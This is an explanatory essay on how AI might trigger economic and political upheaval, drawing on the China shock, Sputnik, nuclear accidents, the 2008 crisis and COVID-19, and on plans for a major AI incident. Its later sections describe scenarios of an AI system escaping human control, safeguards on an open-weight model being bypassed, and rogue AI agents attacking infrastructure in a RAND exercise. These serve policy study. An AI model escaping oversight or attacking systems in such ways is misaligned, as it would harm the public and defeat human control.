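A hypothetical factory town shows why the concentration of job losses matters. The town has 20,000 jobs. In a normal year, 4,000 people lose theirs and local employers fill 4,000 vacancies. If a factory with 2,000 workers closes, 6,000 people compete for those 4,000 vacancies. If the same 2,000 losses are spread evenly across a hundred such towns, each has 4,020 people competing for 4,000 vacancies, and employers can probably make room for one extra applicant per 200 vacancies.

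The town's other jobs then come under threat. Former factory workers eat out less, so restaurants cut staff. House prices and tax receipts fall, leaving the council with less money for schools just as more families need help. A central bank cannot cut interest rates for one town, as it can for a whole country in recession.

Economists had expected workers to move to places with more jobs, but few did, and the harm outlasted the surge in imports, which levelled off around 2010. Autor and colleagues followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 and found that the exposed places eventually regained more jobs than they had lost, but the people who had worked in their factories on average did not recover. Those workers were more likely to stop working altogether or to take worse-paid jobs. The new jobs, in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics, went disproportionately to women, graduates, immigrants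 and members of ethnic minorities, many of whom were working for the first time.

Cheaper goods made up for some of these losses. According to Brookings, the country as a whole gained slightly from the trade. But Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) estimate in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that average real incomes fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones, even after generously counting the savings to shoppers.

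### From lost jobs to votes

In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used the same local comparison to study television ratings, campaign donations and elections. In places more exposed to Chinese imports, people watched more Fox News, and left-wing and right-wing donors gave more to campaigns, but moderate donors did not.

The effect on Congress was larger. The study found that between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The winners in more exposed districts were mostly conservative Republicans, who replaced moderate Democrats. In counties where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, the shock instead helped liberal Democrats, who also replaced moderates.

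In presidential elections, the same gap in exposure added about one percentage point to the Republican candidate's vote share in 2008 and again in 2016. In a separate note, Autor and colleagues calculate that if the shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and so the presidency. The calculation assumes that Chinese imports influenced the election in no other way. The race was so close that many other small causes could equally have decided the result.

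The 11.8-point estimate only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the estimate for conservative Republicans falls just short of it. Republicans' share of the vote in congressional elections barely changed, so their gain in seats depended on narrow wins in competitive districts. A study by Yi Che and colleagues found the opposite effect on presidential votes, though it covered earlier elections and used a different method. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive" and note that the parties had been moving apart since the late 1970s.

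The effect on Congress also came late. It first appeared in 2010, nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization and two years after the financial crisis. Local resentment may have been building all that time, or it may have needed a second shock and a new group of candidates before it affected who won seats. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Riots, votes and lost trust

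English farm labourers rioted in 1830, while workers in American factory towns hit by the China shock expressed their anger in elections. One likely reason is that the factory workers could vote and the farm labourers could not. Unemployment benefits may also have helped prevent riots in America, but two cases are too few to separate the causes. In November 2026, American opponents of data centres also mostly expressed their opposition by voting.

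Both reactions had lasting consequences. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck connect the Swing riots to the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), an earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's study, reported that for decades farmers in the riot areas were slower to adopt new technology and inventors there were slower to patent it. This finding deserves less weight because the published article's abstract omits it. In the United States, support for trade barriers grew in both Democratic and Republican districts exposed to Chinese imports, and tariffs later reached their highest level since the 1930s.

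Neither study of unrest measures trust, which is a separate matter. A vote for an extreme candidate may express contempt for politicians, but it also shows some faith that an election can change things. People who have lost that faith may stay at home, yet the China shock seems to have raised turnout. Other researchers found that the shock increased crime, child poverty and deaths linked to risky behaviour. Such problems can accumulate for years without anyone challenging the government's authority.

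### Whether office workers would fare better

AI threatens a different group of workers. The Economic Innovation Group ranks occupations by the share of their tasks that could take half the time or less with AI. About 27% of American workers are in occupations where that share is at least half. Most of them have a university degree, whereas most of the workers exposed to Chinese imports had no education beyond high school.

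Among factory workers in industries exposed to the China shock, the lowest-paid third lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' pay over the following sixteen years, while the highest-paid third lost almost nothing. The Economic Innovation Group takes this as a reason to worry less about AI. However, an accountant at a failing toy factory in 2003 could take the same skills to a hospital, because Chinese imports did not threaten accounting. If AI could do accounting, it would threaten her factory job and the hospital job at the same time. Her degree might still help her retrain, but the China shock is a poor guide to how much.

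The Economist's leader adds that office workers have more political and social influence than factory workers, so even a small number of layoffs could provoke a backlash. This is plausible, since graduates vote more often and journalists and officials are more likely to listen to them. But influence also depends on where people live. Laid-off factory workers made up enough of the electorate in some districts that a candidate could win by speaking for them. Office workers laid off across the country might swing a close national election but be too few in any one district to decide who represents it.

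Researchers disagree about how scattered job losses from AI would be. In the ten commuting zones most exposed to AI, exposure is only about 1.2 times the average, according to the Economic Innovation Group. Autor also expects AI to affect particular functions within jobs rather than particular industries or regions. But Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University, who has mapped the risk across 784 occupations, predicts a "wired belt" of damaged cities to match the Rust Belt, Fortune (2026) reports. The two sides could both be partly right. A commuting zone can contain a whole city and its suburbs, so an average for the zone would not show the closure of every café around one office district.

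If job losses are widely spread, an interest-rate cut will help more than it could have helped a single factory town. But if the losses are also large, their spread gives workers less protection, because a laid-off worker cannot move to a healthier city when every city is losing the same jobs.

### Faster losses and larger gains

AI could displace workers much faster than Chinese factories did. If the exposed 27% are 43 million people and a tenth of them lose their jobs, that would be 4.3 million job losses. Spread over ten years, these losses would add 1.4% each year to the 30 million jobs that end in an ordinary year. In a single year they would add 14%, and most of the newly unemployed would be looking for similar work. The Economic Innovation Group thinks job losses this fast are unlikely because companies would first have to build far more data centres.

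Both shocks developed gradually. Threshing machines had been spreading for two decades when the riots began, and Chinese imports grew for most of the 2000s before the shift in Congress. Both cases are evidence that a slow loss of work can lead to unrest or political upheaval, sometimes in combination with a bad harvest or a recession. They cannot show what would happen if a similar loss took eighteen months, as in the faster forecasts about AI.

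AI may also bring larger gains. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks it will follow the pattern of the China shock and sees this as good news (Rogelberg, 2026, *The gains will be substantial*). He points out that cheap Chinese parts helped American manufacturers increase their real output by 50% between 2001 and 2024, and he expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. He also cites radiology, where AI has automated some of the work but the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in a decade.

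Autor replies that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat" of the trade shock. Chinese competition hurt American firms as well as their workers, whereas AI will make many firms more productive even as they replace staff. This is closer to what happened in 1830, when the threshing machine raised landowners' profits and cut labourers' pay. The labourers rioted although the country was producing its grain with less effort.

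Larger gains make it easier to compensate the losers, but compensation isn't automatic. Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more a society needs a welfare system that keeps people from losing too much. The American record is discouraging. Fortune reported that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase, recently said the government's promise to retrain factory workers after an earlier trade agreement "didn't work".

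National figures show no job loss from AI on the scale of the China shock. Employers attributed about 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, according to a count that Fortune cites. That is fewer than 1 in 500 of the jobs that end in an ordinary year. Some of those employers cut staff to pay for AI equipment, not because AI was doing the work. But American unemployment also stayed low in the years after China joined the World Trade Organization, even though some factory towns were already in serious trouble. Economists discovered the damage by comparing places. They learned only much later, by following the same workers for two decades, that those workers had benefited little from the recovery.

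## Comparisons with Sputnik, nuclear accidents, the 2008 crisis and COVID-19

The China shock hurt scattered towns over more than a decade, and there was never a single week when Congress had to respond. Some people who want stricter rules for AI hope instead for a sudden accident that AI has plainly caused and that frightens governments into acting. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the head of a leading AI company had privately told him that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case, because governments would then regulate, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Others expect governments to fail to act after such an accident or to respond in a way that makes matters worse. Both sides cite the same few historical crises.

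### Problems, proposals and politics

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published the standard account of how crises change policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the three separate "streams" he described. In the first, problems compete for officials' attention, and a disaster can draw attention to one of them. In the second, experts and campaigners develop proposals, often for years before anyone is interested. The third is politics, which covers which party governs, what interest groups want, and the "national mood", meaning what elected officials believe the public wants. A policy window opens when a problem, a ready proposal and political support coincide, and it usually closes soon afterwards.

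A hypothetical calculation shows the value of having a proposal ready. Suppose that a serious accident happens every five years, that a workable proposal exists half the time, and that the politics are favourable 30% of the time. If these three things are unrelated, 15% of accidents lead to reform (0.5 × 0.3), or about one reform every 33 years. If campaigners always had a proposal ready, the wait would halve to about 17 years, even with accidents no more frequent. In reality the three are related, since a bad enough accident also changes the politics.

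Thomas Birkland defines a potential "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals a danger of it, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that most such events change which issues dominate a field of policy. They also set off a contest between groups trying to widen the issue and groups trying to contain it.

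Attention does not reliably produce laws. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil pollution, as Birkland recounts in *After Disaster*. School shootings also receive enormous attention, but they seldom change policy in the United States because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change. Officials more often act after several similar events.

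Policy can also stay the same because an established group of agencies and companies controls who takes part and how everyone describes the problem. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this arrangement a "policy monopoly", and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) discusses the idea. In their theory, long periods of stability end abruptly when the monopoly breaks down.

By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and the British MP Alex Sobel had a similar bill, according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* (2026). But Kingdon considers a proposal ready only if the people who must pass it find it acceptable. After the July breach of Hugging Face, the White House chose a voluntary accord instead.

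### Eight conditions for a warning shot

Writers on the forum LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers publish, have proposed eight conditions for a warning shot that leads to effective action:

1. It is likely to happen at all.
2. It comes early enough for a response to help.
3. It makes a strong impression.
4. It happens suddenly, so that people do not get used to the harm.
5. It surprises people enough to change their minds.
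6. People attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right.
7. It creates hostility to further AI development.
8. A well-designed response is available, with advocates in a position to promote it.

Two older cyberattacks illustrate the third condition. The less sophisticated one made a far stronger impression. In 2015, hackers used a sophisticated attack to cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021, criminals got into the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the American Southeast. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol.

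Attribution is harder because a pathogen designed with AI might look like any other, and investigators still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that a cyberattack by criminals using AI could look like the work of unusually skilled criminals. Governments would then tighten the security of power companies and leave AI models alone. Most people would have stopped paying attention by the time investigators established what AI contributed.

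The cost of that delay depends on how fast attention fades. If it halves every *h* months, the share left after *t* months is

*A* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

If public interest has a half-life of one month, about 6% of it remains when an investigation reports after four months. This is only a rough estimate, because a startling enough report can revive interest. By the same estimate, nearly everyone who was interested when Hugging Face announced its breach was probably still following the story when OpenAI made its admission five days later.

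Some of the conditions are hard to meet together. An event has to surprise people, but they will not understand it unless somebody has explained the danger beforehand, and the better the explanation, the less surprising the event. The seventh condition also depends on one's goals. The LessWrong writers favour a halt to progress in general AI, so they count it as a failure if a cyberattack leads to more spending on AI for defence. An official who wants to keep the water running could reasonably call the same result a success.

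### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Moscow announced the launch and radio amateurs around the world could hear the satellite's signal, so nobody had to investigate who was responsible. Within a year the United States had created the space agency NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had roughly tripled from its level before the launch.

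The education act shows how a crisis can help pass a proposal that already exists. Bills for federal aid to schools had failed for years, largely because of disputes over racial segregation and church schools. Members of Congress from Alabama were already working on a scholarship plan when Sputnik went up. Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk, urged Senator Lister Hill to present education as a matter of defence, and later said he had invented the act's title.

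Accounts of the public's reaction to Sputnik differ. NASA's history describes awe, surprise and fear. But the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the opinion polls in 1960 and found much less alarm than politicians and newspapers had described, and the historian Kim McQuaid has since argued that the mass panic is largely a myth. The dispute matters less for Kingdon's theory, which concerns the public mood as politicians perceive it. Legislators who believed their voters were frightened had reason to act whether or not they were right. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, held hearings on the American lag within weeks of the launch.

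The same belief contributed to the arms race. A Soviet rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to America, and many politicians concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961, American intelligence had established that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead, but both countries kept building them.

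An AI advance by a rival country would have much in common with Sputnik. The cause would be easy to name, as it was when investors and politicians reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model, and the obvious response would be to build more of the same technology. Sputnik is therefore poor evidence that a shock would bring restraint. Unlike Sputnik, an AI advance would not be visible if a company or government kept it secret. Control of the technology would also not be limited to two governments, because anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas only a state could launch a satellite in 1957.

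### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. But a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the emergency supply. The heat that remained after the shutdown melted about half of the core. Very little radiation escaped, and nobody died at the time. Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents from this case.

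Fear did more immediate harm than radiation after the Three Mile Island accident. Two days after the accident, federal officials misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation, which the state at first resisted. The governor then advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. His advice covered about 3,400 people, but some 140,000 left. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident.

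The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed how Americans ran their reactors. A presidential commission criticised the regulator and the industry, new rules required better training and emergency plans, and by December the industry had founded an institute to inspect its own plants. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that Three Mile Island had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill. The harm from the nuclear accident was hard to see, and people had already taken sides over nuclear power. The accident gets too much blame for the end of reactor building in America. Utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast.

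Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was a far worse accident. Its fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year and resettled more than 200,000 others later. By the end of September 1986, governments had adopted two binding treaties, one on giving neighbours early notice of a nuclear accident and one on helping each other respond.

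Several circumstances made this speed possible. The fallout crossed borders, and other countries could tell from its chemistry that it came from a reactor and from the wind that it came from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had experts who could draft a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev was also promising greater openness. Severity alone would not have been enough, since the Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top rating on the international scale and governments agreed only on a voluntary action plan.

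The 1986 treaties were also modest. They required governments to report accidents but set no standards for building safe reactors. Governments adopted a binding convention on reactor safety in 1994, and Chernobyl's last working reactor ran until 2000. The accident's largest political effect may have been inside the Soviet Union. Gorbachev wrote in 2006 that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse five years after the accident. Few historians would rank it above the failing economy and the national movements in the republics, but the Soviet government's concealment of the accident gave those movements a powerful grievance.

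*Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports a former safety lead's call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before companies release advanced models. The nuclear comparison works well for secrecy and confusion. An AI accident could involve a developer that knows more than it admits, victims in other countries, and officials who give contradictory advice in the first days. The comparison works less well for control, because a nuclear plant has a fixed location, an operator and a regulator that can close it, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, with decades of working relationships between rivals. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a much smaller start.

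### The 2008 financial crisis

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, lending between banks nearly stopped. President Bush's government asked Congress for $700 billion to support the financial system. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, and share prices fell steeply the same day. The House passed a revised version four days later.

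An aide to Democrats in Congress cited 2008 and COVID-19 as evidence that Washington can put party aside in a real crisis, according to PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios. The article's conservative writer disagrees and calls both crises irrelevant to American politics today. The 2008 bailout vote gives the aide some support, but legislators changed their minds after markets fell within hours of their refusal, and a breach of government websites would give them no such signal.

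The longer-term political effects were less encouraging. *Going to Extremes*, by the economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. After a systemic financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. Governments' majorities shrank, parliaments split into more parties, and street protests became more common. Much of this faded within ten years.

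They found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions or after severe economic shocks with other causes. They suggest that voters excuse an oil shock or a war as bad luck, but see a banking crisis as the result of greed, favouritism and failed policy, which they don't excuse. Rescuing the banks adds to the resentment. Far-right parties then offer someone to blame, often foreigners or minorities. The study cannot prove this explanation, and its average hides large differences between countries. In Greece after 2008, a neo-Nazi party entered parliament and the radical left won power, while no far-right party entered the Portuguese parliament for another decade.

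If the explanation is right, who the public blames matters as much as the size of the loss. The public could easily see an AI shock as inexcusable, since AI company leaders have spent years warning about the dangers of their own products. Public anger would probably grow if a government then rescued one of those companies because too much of the economy depended on it. It is much less certain that the far right would gain. American opponents of data centres in 2026 mostly voted for Democrats, who were then the opposition.

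AI also resembles finance in its structure, with a few large firms, many hidden connections between them, and products that outsiders struggle to judge. But AI has no equivalent of a central bank. In 2008 the Federal Reserve could halt a run by lending newly created money. No authority can repair thousands of software flaws overnight, or undo a theft of records by reassuring the public.

### COVID-19

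COVID-19 killed millions of people and dominated politics for two years, but DeLeo and colleagues show that it meets only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was rare but not sudden, since doctors in China had identified the disease weeks before the first American case. It struck the whole world instead of one region. Officials also knew about it before the public did. The American drug regulator issued emergency testing procedures on 4 January 2020, two days before *The New York Times* first mentioned the outbreak.

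COVID-19 still captured attention. The study related the number of disease cases since 1995 to mentions of new diseases in Congress and the press. A one-standard-deviation rise in COVID-19 cases went with a rise of more than 300% in *New York Times* stories, compared with 32% for SARS, an earlier coronavirus. The estimates rest on only nine months of the pandemic, but they show that a steadily rising case count can capture attention, as a sudden explosion does.

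Between March and the autumn of 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response, including a relief package of $2 trillion. Nearly all of them dealt with the damage, through sick pay, loans, tests and benefits. None aimed to prevent another pandemic. Relief came before prevention in the other crises too:

| Crisis | Early response | Time taken | Binding rules to prevent a repeat | Time taken |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
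| Three Mile Island | Presidential commission | 2 weeks | American rules on emergency planning | 17 months |
| Chernobyl | Treaties on notice and assistance | 5 months | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years |
| Lehman Brothers | $700 billion rescue | 18 days | Dodd–Frank Act on banks | 22 months |
| COVID-19 | $8.3 billion in American health spending | 7 weeks from first American case | WHO Pandemic Agreement | 5 years |

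The last column gives the dates when officials or legislators approved the rules, some of which took effect much later. The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot enforce its agreement, which the United States has not joined. It makes sense that help comes before rules, because people in need cannot wait and nobody can write good rules before knowing what went wrong. This order is a problem only if the next accident happens before the rules are ready. The safety convention came eight years after Chernobyl, and in the eight years to 2026 AI went from writing passable paragraphs to breaking into company networks.

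The early weeks of the pandemic brought people together. Damien Bol and colleagues surveyed western Europeans in March and April 2020 and found that lockdowns increased trust in government and satisfaction with democracy. Neighbours shopped for each other, and people in many cities applauded nurses from their windows.

This unity lasted in some countries and quickly broke down in others. By that summer, 72% of Danes told the Pew Research Center that their country was more united than before the pandemic, while 77% of Americans said theirs was more divided. Masks and later vaccines became signs of party loyalty in the United States. Between April 2020 and October 2023, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% to 73%, and most of the drop was among Republicans. Both countries faced the same virus, so the difference must lie largely in how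 leaders behaved and how much people already trusted each other.

Some of the damage to trust may last for decades. Cevat Giray Aksoy, Barry Eichengreen and Orkun Saka used surveys from about 140 countries and found that people who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 had less confidence in their governments and elections for much of their later lives. The epidemics they studied occurred before 2020, and it is too soon to know whether COVID-19 will have the same effect.

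An AI shock might well resemble the pandemic more than Chernobyl. It could build up over months, experts could know about it before the public, and its origin could remain in dispute for years. But it would lack the daily case counts that kept COVID-19 in the news, because nobody has a test for whether AI caused a given computer break-in or layoff. It would also demand less of ordinary people, since few governments would ask them to stay at home for months because of a software attack. That would remove one source of conflict, and perhaps also a sense of shared effort.

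### Whether to hope for a warning shot

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022), who leads an AI research institute, treated COVID-19 as a practice run that governments had failed. He argued that gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study the risk, had few defenders and little money behind it. If governments could not agree to ban it after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, he saw no reason to expect them to restrain AI, which has an enormous industry behind it. A reader added that Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a large spending bill.

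Other readers answered with counterexamples. Governments transformed airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and companies and governments repaired their computers before the year 2000, when many programs would have misread the date. Both examples have limits. The date problem had a fixed deadline and a known solution, and no one profited from leaving it alone. The 2001 attacks also helped the American government win support for invading Iraq, which had taken no part in them.

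US policy on gain-of-function research has changed since Soares wrote. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, reported that President Trump was preparing to crack down on risky virology five years after the pandemic began, and in May 2025 he ordered a halt to federal funding for the most dangerous work. This weakens the claim that the warning had no effect. But the restrictions came late, and much of their support came from people who believed that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which remains unproven. The pandemic gave these people an opportunity to push for restrictions, and they took it once their party was in power.

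Leicht expects something similar with AI. He thinks people who hope for a "wake-up call" rarely say what it would be or who would benefit. If the first scandal involved a faked video of a politician, legislators would regulate video platforms. If it involved jobs, they would call in unions and employers, many of whom distrust the experts who now advise on advanced AI. He thinks the first event matters most because politicians take positions then and seldom revisit them. He compares the danger to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against Germany, which German tanks went around in 1940.

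Nuclear accidents provide evidence against part of this. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but American companies founded an inspection institute afterwards, which became the model for an international one after Chernobyl. DeLeo and colleagues likewise describe windows opening after repeated events. Leicht was also too pessimistic in expecting near misses to go largely unnoticed, since the breach of July 2026 made headlines around the world despite doing little damage. His more important point holds up better, because even a widely reported near miss can lead only to promises.

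Near misses are also ambiguous. An engineer who learns that a system almost failed may conclude either that it is dangerous or that its safeguards work, and managers with a schedule to meet have a reason to prefer the second conclusion. Space shuttle flights before the Challenger explosion in 1986 had returned with damage to the same seals that later failed, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the disaster, called this the "normalization of deviance."

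The AI researcher David Krueger argues that a disaster is not necessary to prompt action on AI. He says public concern has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and that job losses could create pressure to act even if no AI system ever escapes control. He also thinks the usual comparisons are misleading. Politicians could wait for an oil spill before acting because it did not threaten their own lives. AI might threaten them, so he thinks they should treat it as they would a possible war with a rival power. Governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

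That last example only partly supports Krueger's argument, because the American government responded to the early warnings about nuclear weapons by building them. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish the bomb, but they failed to agree on how and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Leaders who take AI equally seriously might also decide that the greatest danger is coming second, as the head of Trump's AI task force has said. Krueger's argument about public opinion is stronger, since American voters restricted data centres in dozens of places without waiting for a catastrophe.

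In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it a fantasy that a large enough shock will make the world respond sensibly. They would not be surprised by a minimal response or one that backfires. They still want people to start organising now, so that somebody is ready if a clear warning comes.

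## Plans for the aftermath of a major AI incident

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic event involving AI. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water, and they expected the public and politicians to revolt afterwards.

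### What the companies were preparing for

Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months, meaning between April and October 2027. She does not say how many people she asked or what they would count as major, so the forecast may be hard to judge afterwards. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through a range of possible events, and that "these scenarios are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

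Security experts take the general danger seriously but disagree about the extreme versions. In February, Axios asked seven former officials and other specialists what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and several pointed to weaknesses at utilities (*The Big One*, 2026). Dario Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called that warning "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Expel sells protection against attacks, so Notch had little to gain by playing the danger down. An attack that stopped card payments for a week would require much less than control of the internet.

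The companies put most of their effort into explaining AI to members of Congress. Executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing in October, but they were preparing a proposal to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. Frightened legislators will need workable drafts, and the developers understand the technology better than almost anyone. But the developers would also be helping to write the rules for an accident they might cause themselves. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, said technology companies have long paid lobbyists to work against what the companies say in public. He cited OpenAI's efforts against compulsory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that no government yet required, including a policy for publicly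 reporting serious incidents.

The heads of the three best-known developers already had different proposals, which Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body that industry would fund and the government would oversee, with voluntary reviews at first. Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. All three concern only the most advanced models.

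The companies' planners listed open-weight models among the obstacles to a shutdown, along with an ageing Congress and an economy that depends on AI investment. A recent attack on South Korean financial firms shows how such models make a shutdown harder. According to the security company CrowdStrike, a hacker from China used Chinese-developed models, including DeepSeek's, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, and used Anthropic's Claude Code to look for places to sell it. If Anthropic had switched Claude off, he could still have used the other models to steal the data.

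### Three emergencies on paper

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, studied whether the US government could notice an AI emergency in time and act on it. They wrote three scenarios and, without running an exercise with officials, worked out how the government might detect each threat, how it might respond, and where it would probably fail.

1. **Loss of control.** A company's model makes its AI research two or three times faster, and the next model makes it ten times faster. The safety team asks for a pause, but executives refuse because a less careful competitor might overtake them. Soon nobody at the company fully understands the experiments, and the system escapes human control.
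2. **Theft.** A company stops work on a powerful model until it has better safeguards. A foreign state steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, probably with an insider's help, and runs it without the safeguards.
3. **Biological weapons.** A company publishes a model's weights because tests suggest that its safeguards will hold. Within a few months somebody finds a cheap way around them, and the model can help people make dangerous pathogens.

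In the first scenario, Wasil and colleagues propose that the government stop the project, secure the weights and call in experts within 48 hours. They think it would then probably nationalise advanced AI development and seek an agreement with China. In the other two scenarios, the government can do little once copies are in circulation, so Wasil and colleagues focus on prevention.

They found gaps at three stages: detection, escalation and response. A 2023 executive order required developers to report safety test results, but a researcher who noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test had no duty to tell anyone. This gap widened when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Escalation could fail because a junior official who receives a warning may not know whom to call, and a senior one may not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. Officials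 had hardly begun to consider how they would respond.

Wasil and colleagues made ten proposals. Three would help the government learn about problems: regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline staffed by trained people, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Five would help it respond: a dedicated emergency office, better training, written plans with fixed triggers, regular drills, and a clear division of duties between agencies. The last two are stronger protection for model weights and coordination with other countries.

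Later events support some of these ideas. A staffed hotline might have got OpenAI's report of the Australian breach to the right officials sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but a resident inspector's access would not depend on the company's goodwill. The scenarios' portrayal of the public is more dated. In the first one, most people are excited about AI's economic potential, which is no longer true in the United States.

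### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

In June 2024, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA held an AI incident exercise with companies at Microsoft's offices in Virginia but did not disclose what the incident was, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). RAND has published much more about its own exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months starting in spring 2025.

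Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. Between 11 and 14 players took the parts of the president's senior national security advisers, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor and chaired the meeting. The group had to agree on what to recommend to the president.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

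Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials, including seven who had held the most senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth run had only officials as players. RAND listed no AI company employees among the players, although the players repeatedly concluded that they would need those companies' help.

The players' recommendations depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed AI agents acting alone, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The first and last responses conflict, because a government cannot mobilise against China and ask it to share network data at the same time.

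A simple calculation shows how sure officials would need to be. Suppose that a response does good worth *G* if the suspicion behind it is right, and damage worth *L* if it is wrong. Acting on the suspicion is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that it is right satisfies

*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

If a mistaken military strike would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would do good, officials should be more than 90% sure they are right before ordering it. They need to be only a little more than 10% sure that a power station needs protection if protecting it unnecessarily would do a ninth as much harm as protecting it when needed would do good. The players looked for measures like this second one, which would do relatively little harm if unnecessary and would help no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications,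 isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous machines.

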